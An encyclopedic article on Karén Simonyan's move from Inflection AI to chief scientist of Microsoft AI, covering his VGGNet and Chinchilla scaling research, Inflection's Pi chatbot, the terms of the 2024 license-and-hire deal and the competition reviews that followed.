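# Karén Simonyan's move from Inflection to chief scientist of Microsoft AI

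## Simonyan's research and Inflection before March 2024

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Karén Simonyan, a deep-learning researcher and co-founder of the start-up Inflection AI, as chief scientist of a new division, Microsoft AI. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, joined Microsoft to run the division. Almost all of Inflection's staff moved too, as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the United Kingdom, found in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Microsoft did not buy the company, which investors had valued at about $4 billion nine months earlier. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection is the most...*, asked whether regulators would allow such an arrangement.

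Simonyan completed a doctorate and postdoctoral work at Oxford. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, then acquired his first company, and he built and led a large-scale deep learning team there as a principal scientist. These details come from a promotional profile that Inflection AI published of its chief scientist. His papers describe his research more precisely. The two most relevant here are about improving a neural network's performance by choosing well what to enlarge.

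### Small filters and deep networks

A convolutional network recognises images by sliding small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Leading networks of 2012 and 2013 began with large filters of 11×11 or 7×7 pixels. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), Simonyan and Zisserman used 3×3 filters almost everywhere and increased the network's depth from 11 layers of weights to 19. The design became known as VGGNet, after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group.

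Three stacked layers of 3×3 filters cover as much of the image as one 7×7 layer, with fewer weights. A unit in the second 3×3 layer depends on a 5×5 patch of the original input, because each of its nine input values already covers a 3×3 patch. A third layer widens the patch to 7×7. If every layer takes in and puts out C channels (a channel is one grid of filter outputs), a 3×3 layer needs 3² × C × C = 9C² weights, so three need 27C². One 7×7 layer needs 49C², which is 81% more. With 256 channels, the three small layers need about 1.8 million weights and the large one about 3.2 million. The stack also applies a non-linear function three times instead of once, which allows finer distinctions between images.

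Simonyan and Zisserman tested this by taking a 13-layer network and replacing each pair of 3×3 layers with a single 5×5 layer. The error on the network's first guess was 7% higher. Adding layers also reduced this error, up to a point. Under one training setting, it fell from 29.6% with 11 layers to 27.0% with 16, but was 27.3% with 19. Very deep networks were hard to train because poorly chosen random starting weights could stall learning. The pair therefore trained the 11-layer network first and copied some of its layers into the deeper ones as a starting point. After submitting the paper, they found that a better method of choosing random starting weights made this unnecessary.

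In 2014 Simonyan's Oxford team came first in the localisation track of the ImageNet Challenge, the main image-recognition contest of the time. Localisation requires a system to also draw a box around the object, and the team's error was 25.3%. It came second in classification with an error of 7.3%, behind GoogLeNet with 6.7%. Simonyan won the challenge, according to Inflection's profile, but this is true only of localisation. Residual networks, whose shortcut connections make far deeper networks trainable, overtook VGGNet from 2015, and many vision systems have since moved to transformers, the design behind today's language models.

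At DeepMind, Simonyan worked on a wider range of systems. Inflection AI credits him with a "key role" in AlphaZero, which mastered board games through self-play; WaveNet, which generates speech; BigGAN, which generates images; and Flamingo, which processes images and text together. "Key role" could mean anything from leading a project to advising on it.

### Dividing a compute budget

The second result concerns language models of the kind called foundation models, which developers train on very large amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The training has two stages. Pre-training is general training on broad data, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills, for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller, chosen dataset. Pre-training a large model costs so much that a developer can usually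 afford to do it only once, so the developer has to get the plan right beforehand.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) is about how to split a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more data. Simonyan is 18th of its 22 authors and is not among the four marked as equal contributors. His authorship is evidence that he worked close to this research, but weak evidence that he directed it.

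Computation here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. A common approximation is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's adjustable weights. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter and token when the model makes its prediction, and four when training corrects it. At a fixed budget, then, doubling the model means halving the data.

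Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each correction during training, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same schedule for all run lengths, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

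The new estimate rests on three methods of analysis. One read the lowest loss (the model's prediction error) for each amount of compute off the training curves. Another fixed nine budgets and looked for the best model size at each. The last fitted a formula to the losses, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term is the penalty for too small a model, and the last term is the penalty for too little data. At the best split, a 1 per cent increase in parameters lowers the loss by the same amount as a 1 per cent increase in tokens. The ideal model size therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α+β). That exponent was 0.46 from the fitted formula and 0.50 and 0.49 from the other analyses, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

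To test the prediction, the team took the budget of Gopher, an existing DeepMind model, and spent it differently on a new one, Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

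The two training runs differ by about 17% in compute under the approximation, but Hoffmann and colleagues treat the budgets as equal and give Gopher's as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, yet it did better in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. The smaller model is also cheaper to run.

The paper's evidence is limited because the team had only two comparable large-scale runs and none in between. A model trained on over four times as much text is also more likely to have encountered test material in training, which is why the paper relies on MMLU rather than on plain text prediction. The uncertainty range for the fitted formula's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is suspiciously narrow, since it excludes both other estimates. A replication attempt, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), partially reconstructed the data and re-examined the reported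 confidence intervals.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use also have to pay for running the model, so many now train small models on far more data than that ratio prescribes.

### Inflection and Pi

Simonyan founded Inflection in March 2022, the same month as the Chinchilla paper, with Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a member of Microsoft's board. Greylock, the venture firm that incubated the company, published the announcement that named Simonyan chief scientist. Inflection was a public benefit corporation. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote that this status legally required the company to weigh stockholders' interests against those of the people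 its products affect and against a stated public purpose.

Inflection's first product, the chatbot Pi (for "personal intelligence"), came out in May 2023. Pi offered friendly conversation and emotional support in short replies, and could remember about 100 turns of dialogue. It did not write code or school essays. Suleyman said in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* (Kahn, 2023) that he hoped these limits would make Pi a little safer, and that an assistant able to carry out tasks would come later. Pi was free, but Inflection was likely to introduce a paid subscription. Kahn doubted that sympathy alone would draw users away from more useful rivals.

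Pi therefore differed from other chatbots largely because of its post-training. Inflection fine-tuned its models for what it called EQ, or emotional intelligence. An advantage in EQ was hard to prove because, as the CMA noted, nobody had an objective measure of it.

In June 2023, Inflection AI announced a $1.3 billion round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chipmaker Nvidia, on top of $225 million from early 2022. Silicon UK, in *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn*, cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter who put the company's valuation at about $4 billion. Part of the investment was cloud-computing credit, so Inflection received less than $1.3 billion in cash. According to BNN Bloomberg, the company did not disclose how much of the investment was credit.

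Inflection was working with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build a cluster of 22,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chips. Suleyman said the cluster would allow models at least ten times larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 (Shin and Kahn, 2023, *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*).

The models that followed were smaller projects. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) describes a training run on 5,000 of those chips that used about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 17 times as many as Gopher. The full cluster could have done that work in under a week at its theoretical peak, which no real run reaches. The company called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world, based on benchmarks it ran before post-training. The announcement gave neither a parameter count nor a token count, so outsiders could not tell how closely Simonyan's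 team had followed the Chinchilla ratio.

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) followed on 7 March 2024. The company said the new model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. By the same measure, its first model had reached 72% with 4%. Willison (2024) wrote in *8th March 2024* that he hadn't known GPT-4's training compute was public, and Inflection did not explain where its figure came from. The technology site The Decoder pointed out that the MMLU score relied on a more elaborate prompt than the earlier model's score, which makes the improvement look larger. It also noted that the model scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and following instructions. Even if Inflection's figure was right, 40% of GPT-4's compute was far from the scale Suleyman had talked about nine months earlier.

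### Difficulties by early 2024

Inflection was already arranging a deal with Microsoft when Inflection-2.5 came out. The CMA cites a letter of intent, dated 1 March 2024, for commitments between the two companies. The reasons are only partly public because the CMA redacted most of the passages on Inflection's troubles, often including the name of whoever was describing them. One unnamed party described challenges in bringing Pi to the standard it needed to keep competing with the leading foundation models.

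Inflection's problems were partly financial. Computing is among the largest costs of any foundation-model developer, and Microsoft told the CMA it believed that Inflection had not yet earned anything from its products. Microsoft also thought subscriptions were unlikely to pay for further models because Pi had too few users. Inflection had started a second business supplying models to companies, but it was at an early stage. One potential customer had considered a test and thought that rivals were developing faster.

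Inflection claimed in March 2024 that it had one million daily and six million monthly users and that growth was accelerating. The CMA found that Pi, unlike many competitors, had not materially increased or sustained its user numbers. The two statements may conflict less than they appear to, because the web data behind the CMA's finding cover only British visits and exclude the mobile app, and the CMA withheld what its figures on monthly active users showed.

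Microsoft also had a motive to describe Inflection as weak, since losing a weak rival does little harm to competition. But the other developers the CMA questioned described it similarly. Several were unfamiliar with Inflection or had never assessed it, and some said that other chatbots had emotional intelligence too. Two did see an advantage in its engineering team and management, and mentioned both Simonyan and Suleyman.

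## The March 2024 appointment and the terms of the deal

Simonyan moved to Microsoft through a license-and-hire deal, in which a company hires most of a start-up's team and licenses its technology without buying the start-up. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had known Suleyman for years. They began discussing a move some months before the announcement, according to Bass (2024), in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder*. During the same period, Inflection was talking to several investors about new funding.

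The letter of intent of 1 March 2024 included commitments to retain the team, but the CMA redacted the details. Papers for Microsoft's board date from 12 March. The CMA also redacted the signing dates of most of the agreements, though a footnote dates one to 18 March. That day, Nadella told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that Suleyman and his team were joining Microsoft. Suleyman explained the deal to Inflection's staff at an event on 19 March, the day of the public announcement.

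### Simonyan's position at Microsoft

Simonyan reported to Suleyman, who became an executive vice president, joined Microsoft's senior leadership team and reported to Nadella. In a memo to all staff, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella made the new division responsible for consumer AI products and research, and above all for Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

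Suleyman took over two existing groups, Mikhail Parakhin's, which ran Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser, and Misha Bilenko's, which worked on generative AI. Kevin Scott remained chief technology officer and stayed in charge of company-wide AI strategy, including system architecture and partnerships. Rajesh Jha remained responsible for the version of Copilot sold with Microsoft's office software. Simonyan was therefore chief scientist of a consumer division, not of all Microsoft's AI work.

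Nadella wrote that Simonyan had led the development of some of the decade's biggest AI breakthroughs, including AlphaZero. Even Inflection's promotional profile had credited him only with a "key role" in AlphaZero, and a memo welcoming a new colleague is weak evidence that he led it.

The memo was also meant to reassure OpenAI, whose models powered Copilot. Nadella called OpenAI Microsoft's most important partner and promised to keep building computing infrastructure for OpenAI's models and products on top of them, but he did not mention training large models at Microsoft. OpenAI congratulated Suleyman and Simonyan by name. In the interview with Bass, Suleyman said the world already had several cutting-edge pre-trained models and the hard part was turning them into products. Nadella added that post-training "may be everything". On this account, Microsoft wanted Inflection's team for the skill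 that had set Pi apart.

Robison suspected that Microsoft also wanted to depend less on OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $16 million in Mistral, a French competitor, the month before, and was reportedly developing cheaper AI of its own. Microsoft AI later trained its own models, which supports Robison's suspicion.

### The parts of the deal

The hiring began with a waiver and release, in which Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment and promised not to sue Microsoft for recruiting the staff. The CMA describes it as a condition precedent, meaning Microsoft's job offers and the other agreements depended on it. The waiver is good evidence that the two companies arranged the move together, because an employer recruiting people one by one would not normally ask their old company's shareholders for consent.

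Microsoft then made an individual offer to every Inflection employee. Those who accepted ended their contracts with Inflection and signed new ones with Microsoft. Microsoft told the CMA that no offer depended on anyone else's answer, that it had set no minimum number of acceptances, and that some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Almost all of the staff, about 70 people according to press reports, joined Microsoft, although Nadella's memo had mentioned only "several members" of the team.

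The non-exclusive licence let Microsoft use Inflection's intellectual property, while Inflection still owned it and could use it or license it to others. It covered all the intellectual property relevant to developing foundation models and chatbots that Inflection had at the date of the agreement. The licence also let Microsoft sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, its cloud service, for several years, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*.

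Microsoft increased the balance available on a line of credit it had previously given Inflection and removed restrictions on how the start-up could spend the money. Siegler, in *This is Expensive Coffee*, quotes a report by The Information that the line was worth $140 million. Inflection could use it for running costs and for Microsoft's services, so some of the money was likely to go back to Microsoft.

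The new staff at Inflection also needed help, because nearly everyone who knew how its systems worked had left. Under a transition services agreement, Microsoft assigned some of the people it had just hired to give Inflection temporary engineering and technical support.

Finally, Microsoft gained access to computing clusters. The CMA redacted both the terms and Microsoft's reason for wanting them. But Inflection had more capacity than it needed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million* (2024) reported that it was trying to offload some of it and wanted a partial refund from CoreWeave, its cloud provider. Siegler multiplied the 22,000 H100 chips that Inflection had mentioned by a price of about $30,000 each, got $660 million, and wondered whether the closeness to the deal's reported price was a coincidence. It probably was, because Inflection had trained Inflection-2 on only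 5,000 of these chips, and the refund it wanted from CoreWeave suggests that it was renting at least some of its capacity.

### What Microsoft paid

The CMA redacted every sum, so the figures come from the press. Two days after the announcement, The Information reported a total of about $650 million. A Bloomberg source divided this into $620 million for the licence and around $30 million for the waiver. Fast Company later reported that the companies had confirmed the $620 million, and put the waiver at $33 million.

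The new employees' pay was in addition to Microsoft's payment to Inflection. An anonymous source with direct knowledge of the deal told Fast Company that the total, including pay, was likely to exceed $1 billion. If that single estimate is right, pay for the team of about 70 would be roughly $350 million or more. Suleyman's package included Microsoft stock that vests over ten years. Neither company disclosed what Simonyan received.

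The $650 million is about 16% of Inflection's $4 billion valuation in June 2023, but the two figures measure different things. The valuation was a price for all of the company's shares and reflected investors' hopes for it. Microsoft received no shares, and Inflection kept its models, its chatbot and any remaining cash. The returns to investors better show how far those hopes had fallen.

The Information, as Siegler quotes it, reported that investors in the first large round would receive 1.5 times what they had put in, and investors in the 2023 round 1.1 times. If these multiples applied to the whole of each round, Inflection owed far more than Microsoft had paid it:

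| Round | Invested | Reported return | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | $225 million | 1.5 times | $338 million |
| June 2023 | $1.3 billion | 1.1 times | $1.43 billion |
| Both | $1.525 billion | | about $1.77 billion |

The licence fee could easily cover the early investors. An internal document seen by Fast Company put the expected cost of buying back shares at $380 million, at $1.50 for every dollar of equity. At that rate, the sum covers about $253 million of investment, which is close to the size of the first round but far less than the two rounds combined. Hu and Varghese also reported, in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*, that Inflection was using the fee to pay Greylock, the hedge fund Dragoneer and some other investors 1.5 times their investment, but they did not mention the lower multiple.

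It is harder to explain how Inflection repaid the 2023 investors. After spending $380 million, it would have had about $270 million left of Microsoft's payment, and would have needed almost $1.2 billion more to return 1.1 times the full round. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that Inflection added its own cash on hand. But it can hardly have had that much, because part of the $1.3 billion had come as cloud credit and the company had been training models for nine months. The 1.1 times return therefore probably applied to a smaller sum, such as the cash investors had put in. Siegler had guessed that much of the round consisted of credits from Microsoft and perhaps a similar arrangement with Nvidia, which would leave fewer investors to repay. The Information, however, reported that the vast majority of the funding came from investors other than Microsoft. It is not known how much cash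 Inflection had left, or whether Microsoft, which had invested in both rounds, took a payout.

Reports also conflict on who kept shares. Fast Company's document describes a buy-back, but McKay wrote in *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* that investors would be repaid and keep their equity. Hoffman's public statement fits McKay's version. He promised investors a good outcome and said he expected "good future upside", which they could get only if they still owned part of the company. Inflection may have bought back some shares and left the rest.

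### Purchase or recruitment

Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option, because combining the businesses would have brought no material benefit. It already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. It said it took the licence so that its new staff could use what they knew without the risk of a lawsuit. The licence protected Microsoft even if it never used the software. A Microsoft source gave The Information a similar explanation for the licence and added that the likely plaintiffs were Inflection's investors.

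This would answer the investor Nathan Benaich's question at the time, reported by McKay, of why Microsoft would pay for Inflection's models when it had access to OpenAI's better ones. It also suggests that Microsoft paid much of the $620 million for legal protection rather than software. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its stated reasons only "to an extent". Some documents pointed to further motives, which the CMA redacted.

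Critics saw the deal as an acquisition in all but name. The technology writer Om Malik argued on om.co (2024) that the licence fee was a way around Washington's hostility to large technology companies buying start-ups, and predicted that others would copy it. GZERO Media thought the deal was as close to an acquisition as possible without buying the company. Venky Ganesan of Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told reporters that the biggest technology companies would now make acquisitions this way, getting the team and the intellectual property without review by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, told Hu and Varghese that Inflection would be "a shell of its former self" and that the deal could be seen as an effort to reduce competition.

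The deal resembled an acquisition in some ways. Almost the whole team moved, the shareholders agreed to it, and at least some of them got their money back with a profit. But if Microsoft had bought Inflection, it would also have owned the models and the brand, and could have stopped Inflection from supplying Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's lack of interest in Pi does not explain the structure very well, since it could have bought the company and closed the chatbot. A Microsoft spokesperson declined to comment on whether the company had designed the deal to avoid a lengthy antitrust review. Competition authorities had to decide separately whether the deal was legally a merger.

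Hoffman was on both sides of the deal. He had been a Microsoft director since 2017, sat on Inflection's board and was a partner at Greylock. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting* for 2024 lists the licence in its section on related-party transactions. Greylock's funds and a separate company, Reprogrammed Interchange, each held less than 10% of Inflection, and Hoffman might count as an owner of both stakes under the disclosure rules. He took no part when Microsoft's board reviewed and approved the deal and, according to McKay, also stayed out of the vote at Inflection, but he still had a financial interest in a company that Microsoft was paying. Microsoft's board continued to class him as an independent director, and shareholders re-elected him with 99% of the vote (Microsoft, 2025).

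### Inflection after the deal

Inflection appointed Sean White, formerly chief research and development officer at the software organisation Mozilla, as chief executive on the day of the announcement. Hoffman stayed on as a director. White planned to turn Inflection into an "AI studio" that would help other businesses train and adapt models. The company had already begun moving in this direction. It kept its technology but had to rebuild its staff. A new management team followed in May.

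Inflection kept Pi running, although Bass had reported that the company was leaving the consumer chatbot business and Robison had called Pi soon to be extinct. In August 2024, the company limited how many messages people could send for free. White explained in Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) that some people sent many messages a minute for hours at a time, and that Inflection could use fewer chips without affecting many others. Inflection also let users export their conversations, which made it easier to take them to a competitor.

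In October 2024, Inflection AI opened its programming interface, which lets other companies' software use its models, to developers who had been on the waiting list since March. It launched a version for large companies at the same time and described itself as "refounded" under White. In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White said that a year after the deal he was focusing more on practical business uses and less on pursuing superintelligence.

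By 2026 Inflection had returned to the consumer market. Two years earlier, Suleyman had said it could not find an effective business model there. Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (2026) reported in August on Inflection's new companion product. According to a summary on thenote.app, Pi Journeys is supposed to adapt to a user's stage of life and help the user remember things about the people close to them. White, still chief executive, argues that current assistants are too transactional. He also sees an opening because many competitors now focus on businesses and software developers, the customers Inflection turned to in 2024.

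## How competition authorities treated the deal

The British, German and EU authorities all concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger in substance, but none stopped it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published the fullest reasoning. It called for comments in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry on 16 July and cleared the deal on 4 September (*Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024).

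The CMA can review a deal only if it creates what British law calls a relevant merger situation. Two enterprises must come under common ownership or control. In addition, either the target must have UK turnover above a set threshold, which was £70 million at the time, or the two businesses must together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Once a completed deal is public, the CMA normally has four months to act.

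The CMA extended its deadline by 20 working days by agreement, and the countdown also stopped from 9 May to 12 June because the parties had failed to comply with formal demands for information. In its decision, the CMA did not say which company was at fault or whether it had a reasonable excuse. Without that pause of about five weeks, the deadline would have fallen in mid-August, only a month after the formal inquiry opened, instead of on 20 September.

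### Whether Microsoft acquired an enterprise

Under UK merger law, an enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, whatever legal entity carries them on. "Bare assets" are equipment, staff or rights that a company could have obtained separately on the open market. The UK Supreme Court explained the distinction in a 2015 case about the ferry company SeaFrance. Merger control should not apply to a company that merely buys what it needs for its own growth. The CMA therefore had to ask whether Microsoft got more than it could have bought separately, and whether the extra value came from the assets having worked together at Inflection.

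Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that Inflection's staff had resigned individually and accepted separate offers that did not depend on one another, and that companies in a competitive labour market routinely hire from each other. It also said that Inflection still owned Pi and its technology and therefore decided what happened to them, and that the new staff worked on Copilot, which Microsoft already had.

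Microsoft also described Inflection as a single business, an AI studio whose chatbot, Pi, demonstrated its technology and whose sales to companies would pay for it. On this view, no business had moved to Microsoft because the studio had not. When Inflection announced limits on the free use of Pi in August 2024, Microsoft cited this as further evidence that Pi would remain with Inflection.

The CMA replied that part of a business is enough and that the law sets no minimum size. It focused on consumer AI development. Software in this field soon becomes obsolete unless people who understand it keep working on it, so the development team is the core of the business. A team and its know-how could be an enterprise even without other assets. The licence strengthened this conclusion, and the CMA did not need Microsoft's access to computing clusters to reach it.

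The CMA then looked for economic continuity, meaning that the activity carried on under its new owner. Inflection's team arrived with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", which similar engineers recruited on the open market would not have had. The team could start on Copilot immediately, including its emotional intelligence and the fine-tuning of its models. The CMA therefore considered the whole worth more than its parts. The separate employment contracts made little difference, since almost everyone moved anyway. Microsoft was willing to hire any one person without the rest, but the CMA would expect that when developers compete hard for staff.

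Outsiders can't easily judge how closely the team's work at Microsoft followed its old plans. The CMA cites board papers, Suleyman's speech to staff and project documents from before and after the deal, but redacted nearly all of their content. The public evidence is mostly contractual, namely the waiver and the help that Inflection needed from its former engineers.

The standard of proof was also low, since at this first stage the CMA only has to believe that there "is or may be" a relevant merger situation. Microsoft had little reason to contest that finding in court after winning clearance.

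### ChatGPT and the 25% test

Inflection did not meet the turnover threshold, so the CMA's power to review the deal depended on the share of supply test. The CMA measured visits to chatbot websites from the UK in February 2024, the last full month before the deal. Microsoft provided figures from the web analytics company SimilarWeb for 14 chatbots, which the public decision gives as ranges:

| Chatbot | February 2024 | April 2024 |
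|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Pi | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| These three together | 60–70% | 60–70% |
| Gemini | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude | 0–5% | 5–10% |

Copilot and Pi together had at most 10% of the visits. The deal met the test only because the CMA also counted OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, as Microsoft's. The test requires only some increase in the combined share, so Pi's contribution could be tiny.

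Microsoft objected that employees have no market share, and that Pi and its users had stayed with Inflection. The CMA answered that the team had competed through Pi before the deal and through Copilot after it, so Pi's last market share was the best measure of what Microsoft had acquired. This is the least natural step in the CMA's argument, because it attributes to Microsoft the visits to a website that Microsoft never acquired. But the CMA has wide legal discretion in choosing a measure.

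The missing data are a smaller problem. Microsoft had selected the 14 chatbots as best it could, and adding others would lower the combined share. But the omitted chatbots would need 1.4 times as many visits as all 14 put together to bring that share from 60% down to 25%. That is more than twice as many visits as ChatGPT had.

The CMA counted ChatGPT because British merger law lets it treat two businesses as one if one can materially influence the other's policy. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in the law. The others are de facto control, which means being able to determine a company's policy without owning a controlling interest, and owning a controlling interest. The CMA believed that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019, but it was still investigating the partnership when it decided the Inflection case.

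That investigation ended six months later, when the CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that the partnership did not create a relevant merger situation. The decision is compatible with counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because the CMA again found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft had acknowledged this influence in May 2024, although OpenAI at first denied it.

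The CMA was too late to review Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, so only a later increase in Microsoft's influence to de facto control could have counted as a new merger. The CMA had suspected such an increase after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he returned within days. In March 2025 it found no such increase, particularly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. That decision therefore supports the second step of the Inflection case.

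### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA still had to decide whether the deal created a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. If so, it could have sent the deal to an in-depth second phase. When a company absorbs a close rival, customers lose an alternative, and the company can raise prices or spend less on quality and new products. The CMA looked for this harm in the worldwide markets for consumer chatbots and foundation models.

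Among the 14 chatbots, Pi ranked tenth by UK visits in February 2024 and was far smaller than the ninth. Its share remained roughly level from January to April. The CMA warned that shares were a poor guide to a market in which developers kept launching new products, so it also examined the companies' internal documents. Microsoft's staff regularly compared their products with those of other developers, but only a few of their documents mentioned Inflection. The CMA found no evidence that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. The documents are more persuasive than Microsoft's statements to the CMA, because a company worried about a rival usually discusses it in its everyday papers.

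Pi's small size would have mattered less if the service had been about to grow. Inflection's model was broadly similar to many competitors', but other developers disagreed about the value of emotional intelligence, Pi's speciality. Some expected it to become more important as assistants improved, while one thought it would help in uses such as online therapy but continue to give chatbots only a marginal advantage. The CMA concluded that competitors could easily copy Pi's features if users came to value them. Some of those competitors had also begun to sell assistants that could carry out tasks.

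The CMA agreed with two competitors that the team was an advantage. But one source, whose name it redacted, considered other teams just as strong, and the CMA found no strong capacity for innovation compared with Inflection's rivals. This is consistent with its view of the team as an enterprise, because an enterprise can be of any size, while harm to competition requires the loss of a rival that posed a competitive threat.

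There is less evidence on foundation models, because Inflection had barely begun supplying them to companies. Few of its internal documents discussed the plan to do so, and those that did treated it as secondary to personal AI. Microsoft did not routinely monitor Inflection in this market either. The potential customer that thought rivals were developing faster also said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could give their models a comparable personality. Another potential customer saw nothing that made Inflection stand out.

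Both analyses concern the loss of Inflection as a competitor. The CMA did not separately examine whether Microsoft's hiring of a scarce team all at once had made it harder for other developers to find staff.

### The United States

The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before they complete a large acquisition, and then to wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The Act covers acquisitions of shares, certain other ownership interests, and assets. The basic threshold for filing was $119.5 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The reported $620 million licence fee was more than five times that amount.

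It was less clear that Microsoft had acquired anything the Act covers. It received no shares, and hiring employees is not in itself an acquisition of assets, because employees are not property. An exclusive licence can count as an acquisition of assets because the owner gives up rights to the buyer, but a non-exclusive licence transfers no such rights. The main parts of a licence-and-hire deal, taken separately, can therefore all fall outside the filing requirement.

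The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* points out, using Inflection as an example, that structuring a deal to avoid the reporting requirement violates the HSR rules. Microsoft's reasons for structuring the deal as it did therefore matter legally.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the FTC had demanded documents from both companies to find out whether Microsoft had designed the deal to avoid review. Microsoft replied that the agreements had let it recruit a team for Copilot while Inflection continued as an independent business, and said it was confident it had met its reporting obligations. Press reports in November 2024 described a much wider FTC investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI.

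As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published a finding on Inflection or announced an outcome of the wider investigation. In January 2025, it published a staff report on cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, a different kind of arrangement (FTC, 2025).

In 2026, FTC officials spoke about license-and-hire deals in general, usually calling them "acqui-hires". On 15 January, Commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures" and said the agency could examine such deals even when nobody had filed, Bloomberg Law reported. The next day, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in an interview that the agency was "beginning to examine" whether such deals were attempts to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). His comment came 19 months after the press had reported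 an inquiry into the same question at Microsoft, which suggests that the earlier inquiry had not produced a settled policy.

Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* that the FTC's top antitrust official went further in March, saying these deals appear designed solely to avoid reporting. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) also urged both agencies not to let large technology companies escape the usual reviews.

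Besides the avoidance of a filing, the law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) describes the concern that a large company can weaken a young competitor by taking its staff, even without buying it. All of these are statements of intent, and no authority had yet unwound such a deal when The Star's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) appeared in January.

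### The European Union and Germany

The European Commission normally reviews mergers only between companies with large turnovers, and Inflection's turnover was too small. But Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a smaller merger that affects trade between them and threatens competition within their territory. In July 2024 the Commission judged that the deal qualified and invited requests, and seven states submitted them.

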